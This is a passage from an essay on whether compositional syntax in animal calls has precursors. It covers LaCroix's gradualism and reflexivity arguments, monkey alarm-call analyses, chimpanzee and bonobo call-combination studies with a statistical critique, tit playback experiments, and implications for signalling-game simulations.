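LaCroix starts from gradualism, the view that language developed from animal communication in many small steps. If compositionality developed that way, we would expect simpler forms of it in other species. LaCroix found little evidence of such forms, most of it from *Cercopithecus*, a genus of African forest monkeys.

LaCroix finds it implausible that these monkeys and humans inherited the ability to combine calls from a shared ancestor, and concludes that the monkeys developed it separately, as bats and birds did wings. The last common ancestor of these monkeys and the great apes, including humans, lived about 25 million years ago. If it already combined calls in a rudimentary way, almost all its other descendants must have lost the ability. A few monkeys would have kept it unchanged for more than 20 million years, while the human line turned it into full language in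 about two million years or less.

He also doubts that a simpler form is possible. In *Accounting for Polysemy and Role Asymmetry in the Evolution of Compositional Signals* (2019), he writes that compositionality "appears to be a binary feature", which a system either has or lacks. If so, a gradual account would still need one large jump.

LaCroix's remaining complaint is that models don't account for the different roles of sender and receiver. Combining signals lets a sender use a smaller vocabulary, but his replacement test showed that the receiver in Barrett's game gains nothing from it. He therefore proposes to call a signal compositional only if its structure benefits both players. His objection is a good reason to build better receivers, as Freeborn did, but it doesn't justify giving up on explaining compositionality.

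The argument about precursors has a gap even without new evidence. The human line separated from that of chimpanzees and bonobos several million years ago, and all the intermediate species are extinct. Compositionality could have developed gradually in those species and left no trace in any living relative. No other living ape habitually walks upright as people do, but biologists don't conclude that upright walking appeared suddenly or that they should explain something else instead.

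### Reflexivity as an alternative

LaCroix would rather explain reflexivity, the ability to use communication to talk about communication. People do this when they ask what a word means or tell someone they have misused one. His models use a broader version of the idea, in which individuals can use the signals they already have to influence how they develop new ones. For example, a group with a signal for "wrong" could use it to correct a young member that gives the leopard call for an eagle. Better communication would then make further communication easier to learn, creating a feedback loop.

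LaCroix uses the term "modular composition" for the process that builds complexity, in which individuals first learn simple skills separately and then combine them. The players in his NAND game did this when they combined "always true" with negation. In his *Summary of Dissertation*, he argues that hierarchical structure can arise this way, and that compositional syntax is therefore a by-product of reflexivity.

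He accepts that other animals have neither reflexivity nor compositional syntax, and prefers reflexivity because he thinks it has precursors. *Reflexivity, Functional Reference, and Modularity* (2021) traces an early form of it to functional reference, in which an animal's call stands for something in particular, such as a leopard. But a leopard call seems at least as far from a comment about calls as a pair of calls is from a phrase. If a leopard call counts as a precursor of reflexivity, it is hard to see why a pair of calls shouldn't count as a precursor of compositional syntax.

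The two targets may also overlap. A word like "not" operates on the meaning of another word, so a population that acquired such a word would have moved towards both targets. LaCroix's simulations don't yet explain how a population could acquire one, since the players either chose from ready-made operations or needed only intersection.

### Titi monkeys and Campbell's monkeys

Titi monkeys, which live in South America, have two alarm calls, A and B. Researchers placed model predators in the trees and on the ground and recorded the responses:

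| | Raptor | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| In the canopy | a series of A | one A, then a series of B |
| On the ground | a series of A, then a series of B | a series of B |

The four situations have the same structure as the four coloured shapes, with predator and place as the attributes. But neither call stands for a predator or a place, since each occurs in three of the four situations. Steinert-Threlkeld presents an analysis by the linguist Philippe Schlenker and colleagues, in which the calls have more general meanings:

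- B is true at time t if something noteworthy is happening at t.
- A is true at t if there is a serious alert at t that does not concern the ground.
- A longer sequence is true at t if its first call is true at t and the rest is true at t + 1.

The sequence ABB is true if there is a serious alert above the ground at one moment and something noteworthy at each of the next two. The composition is intersective because each call adds a condition and the sequence is true when all the conditions hold. Order matters only because each call describes its own moment. Hearers have to infer the predator from these general meanings and from assumptions about how callers choose their calls. Steinert-Threlkeld has reservations about this analysis, and Mélissa Berthet and colleagues argued in 2018 that the correct analysis isn't purely intersective.

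Campbell's monkeys, a *Cercopithecus* species, provide the best-known candidate for non-intersective composition. They have an eagle call, *hok*, and a general alert, *krak*, and can add *-oo* to either. In Schlenker's analysis, *-oo* weakens the call, so that *hok-oo* or *krak-oo* applies to a disturbance that would justify the original call but is weak by that call's standards.

This is non-intersective because the standard of comparison depends on the call that *-oo* attaches to. A distant eagle could be a mild threat for an eagle but still worse than most things that alarm monkeys, such as falling branches. It would justify *hok-oo* but not *krak-oo*, although both *hok* and *krak* apply to it. If *-oo* stood for a fixed set of mild disturbances, the eagle would be either in that set or outside it, whichever call came first. Intersection fails in the same way for "skilful climber" and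 "skilful cook". Pietroski could reply that *-oo* works like "big" in "big ant", with R supplying the comparison class, so the example doesn't settle whether human language needs a rule other than conjunction.

Researchers also disagree about what *krak* means. Townsend, Engesser and colleagues (2018), in *Compositionality in animals and humans*, describe *krak* as a leopard alarm and *krak-oo* as a call for a range of disturbances. If so, *-oo* widens the meaning of *krak*, which intersection cannot do. *Labels, cognomes, and cyclic computation* notes that *krak* seems to have different meanings in two populations. A general meaning could still explain the link with leopards. Because a caller would have used *hok* for an eagle and *krak-oo* for something mild, a hearer can infer that plain *krak* probably means a serious threat of another kind.

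Playback experiments have shown that listeners respond differently to calls with and without the suffix. But the repertoire contains only three calls with *-oo*: *krak-oo*, *hok-oo* and *wak-oo*. A monkey could easily memorise all three as separate words.

### Chimpanzees

LaCroix wrote in 2019 that researchers had found nothing similar in any great ape. Two studies published in 2025 challenge this claim. The larger one, *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion* (Girard-Buttoz, Neumann and colleagues, 2025), analysed 4,323 utterances by 53 wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. Of these, 3,589 were single calls and 734 were two-call combinations. The researchers studied the 16 combinations that at least ten individuals had produced.

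They used the events in which chimpanzees produced a call, such as feeding, travel or greeting, as a guide to its meaning. For each call and combination, they estimated how often it went with each of 22 events and then calculated the distance between these profiles:

d = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the proportions for event i. Suppose call C occurs half the time during feeding and half during travel, call A occurs only during play, and the combination AC occurs only during travel. The distance from AC to C is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, and the distance from AC to A is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The combination is closer to C, so A appears to narrow the meaning of C.

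| Proposed mechanism | Combination | Main uses of the parts alone | Main use together |
|---|---|---|---|
| New meaning | hoo + pant | hoo: feeding, travel; pant: approach, affiliation, play | nesting |
| Clarification | panted hoo + scream | panted hoo: joining others, travel, feeding, calling between parties; scream: receiving aggression | joining others, travel |
| Addition | hoo + grunt | hoo: feeding, rest, travel; grunt: approach, feeding | feeding, sometimes rest |

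Order also mattered in two of the four pairs of calls that the chimpanzees combined both ways round.

Only the middle row of the table suggests non-intersective composition. The combination in the first row is an idiom, since nesting has little to do with either call. The third is close to a standard case of intersection, because feeding is the only event that commonly accompanies both calls. The middle combination never occurred when the caller was receiving aggression, the event most typical of screams. The scream therefore seems to change what the panted hoo conveys instead of adding its usual meaning. But if screams express something broader, such as strong arousal, intersection could explain this combination too.

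The categories are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, points out that only one combination clearly fits clarification and only one clearly fits addition, while several others fit both.

### Bonobos

Berthet and colleagues made a stronger claim about bonobos. They found four compositional call combinations and judged three non-trivial, meaning that one call modifies the other. *Bonobo communication shares many structural similarities with human language* lists the three as high hoot with low hoot, peep with whistle, and peep-yelp with high hoot.

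The data consist of 735 observations of 30 bonobos and cover seven single calls and 19 combinations. Each observation was coded for 336 features of the situation, such as what the caller was doing and how others responded. A statistical method placed observations with similar features close together in a "semantic space", and the researchers compared the average position of each combination with those of its parts. They explain in ScienceAlert's *Bonobo communication reveals a stunning kinship to human speech* that a compositional combination must consist of calls with different meanings, and its meaning must differ from theirs but derive from them. They counted it as non-trivial if its meaning was more than the sum of its parts.

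For example, they interpreted the high hoot as "pay attention to me" and the low hoot as "I am excited". The combination seemed to mean that the caller wanted attention because it was in distress.

Distances in such a space can't easily separate modification from intersection. Suppose each of the two hoots suits ten kinds of situation, and only fights suit both. An intersective combination would then occur only in fights, which are untypical of either hoot alone. It would appear to have a new meaning related to distress, even though neither hoot had modified the other.

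Klaus Zuberbühler, whose monkey studies supplied most of LaCroix's evidence, called the bonobo study "unique and highly valuable" in a comment to Science Media Centre Spain. A sceptic quoted in Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* asked whether the same method would find non-trivial compositionality in bacteria.

In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) ran a more severe version of that test by replacing the bonobo data with random numbers. The method still produced at least one significant comparison in 34.5 per cent of 10,000 simulated datasets, and in 84.3 per cent when they kept the gaps in the original data and randomised the rest. They had expected about 5 per cent. That benchmark may be too strict, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Eight independent comparisons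 without correction would produce at least one in 34 per cent of datasets, but this would hardly explain a rate of 84 per cent.

Wartel and colleagues then shuffled the call labels in the real data, recalculated the whole space each time and measured how well the calls separated. In about 26 per cent of the shuffled datasets, the calls separated at least as well as they did with the real labels. The researchers conclude that the study provides no statistically significant evidence of compositionality in bonobos.

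The bonobo result is best treated as unproven, but the new test doesn't show that bonobo calls lack compositional meaning. The test gives every call type equal weight, even though the combinations averaged only nine recordings each, compared with about 81 for each single call. Noise in the rare combinations could hide real differences among the common calls. The chimpanzee study used far fewer features and more recordings, and Wartel and colleagues say it avoids some of these problems.

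If the ape findings hold up, they weaken LaCroix's argument about precursors. Chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest relatives, so all three species could have inherited the habit of combining calls from a common ancestor. University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* infers that our ancestors were already using compositionality at least 7 million years ago. The chimpanzee data give some support to the weaker claim that these ancestors combined calls in meaningful ways, but not to the claim that one call modified another.

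### Evidence of a rule

Klinedinst thinks all these studies leave two simpler explanations open. The calls may be separate utterances that happen to come close together, or the animals may have learned the combination as a unit. Productivity rules out the second explanation for human language, because someone who knows "bad dancer" and learns the word "mopper" immediately understands "bad mopper". Klinedinst notes that nobody has identified a general rule in bonobo calls that relates the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole across different combinations.

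An experiment with birds comes closest to the human test. Japanese tits give an alert call, ABC, followed by a recruitment call, D, to get others to help mob a predator. Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues replaced D with *tää*, the recruitment call of willow tits, which live in the same area. The Japanese tits responded to the artificial sequence much as they do to their own. This resembles the replacement test for signalling games, except that the birds already understood the substitute.

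Klinedinst objects that Japanese tits may not have needed to learn the willow tits' call. European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of black-capped chickadees, which they don't live alongside, so the species' calls may share some inherited acoustic pattern. The evidence for learning would be clearer if Japanese tits that had never lived near willow tits failed to respond to the call.

Even if the birds use a rule, it may be intersection. When a caller both warns of danger and asks for company, listeners can infer that they should mob something. Pied babblers combine alert and recruitment calls in a similar way.

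These experiments also address LaCroix's complaint about roles better than the ape studies do. They test the receiver by playing calls to other animals, whereas recordings of when an animal calls reveal only the sender's side of the code.

### Whether compositionality can develop in stages

If intersection and modification are separate steps, compositionality could evolve in stages. A species could first give two calls together when both apply, as titi monkeys may do, and later develop a call that modifies others. *Utterance evolution*, a review of animal communication, describes a series of broadly similar transitions, from sequences of meaningful signals to combinations that add or alter meanings. It also reports that infant chimpanzees mostly use single signals while adults rely on combinations.

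LaCroix himself has looked for intermediate cases. In his 2019 draft, he asks whether there is a "grey area" between non-compositional communication and language, and his dissertation, *Complex Signals* (2020), has a chapter called "Degrees of Compositionality". Even a yes-or-no definition would allow gradual development, since a population could begin with one combination that follows a rule and add others later, while most of its messages remained holistic.

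Graded measures only partly support this reply. They can rate a code as more or less compositional, but they don't distinguish intersection from modification, and a high score doesn't show that each step towards it would have helped the animals.

The Campbell's monkey suffix *-oo* suggests how the second step could be small. If *-oo* originally occurred only with *krak*, "mild" and "mild by the standards of *krak*" would have applied to the same disturbances. The monkeys could then have started with the first meaning, which is intersective, and shifted to the second without changing their behaviour. The difference would have appeared only when a monkey first added *-oo* to *hok*. This is speculation, but it shows that a gradual path is possible for modifiers of this kind.

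### What animal calls imply for simulations

If most animal combinations are intersective, standard signalling games are reasonable models of them. Barrett's game is enough to model alarm and recruitment calls, and a simulation that produces only intersection may correctly describe an early stage of communication, though it would not explain function words.

Clear evidence of modification in monkeys would make the limits of the simulations harder to explain, because male Campbell's monkeys have only about six call types, while neural agents often have thousands of possible messages. Non-intersective composition would then require neither a large vocabulary nor anything like human grammar. Researchers would have to look for its cause elsewhere, perhaps in how a threat's severity depends on its type.

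Researchers could also use simulations to run a test that is difficult in the wild. They could expose agents to threats of several kinds and degrees, let them learn *krak*, *hok* and *krak-oo*, and withhold *hok-oo*. If the receiver had learned an intersective meaning for *-oo*, it should expect a threat that is mild by general standards when it first gets *hok-oo*, whereas if it had learned that *-oo* modifies the call, it should expect a threat that is mild for an eagle.
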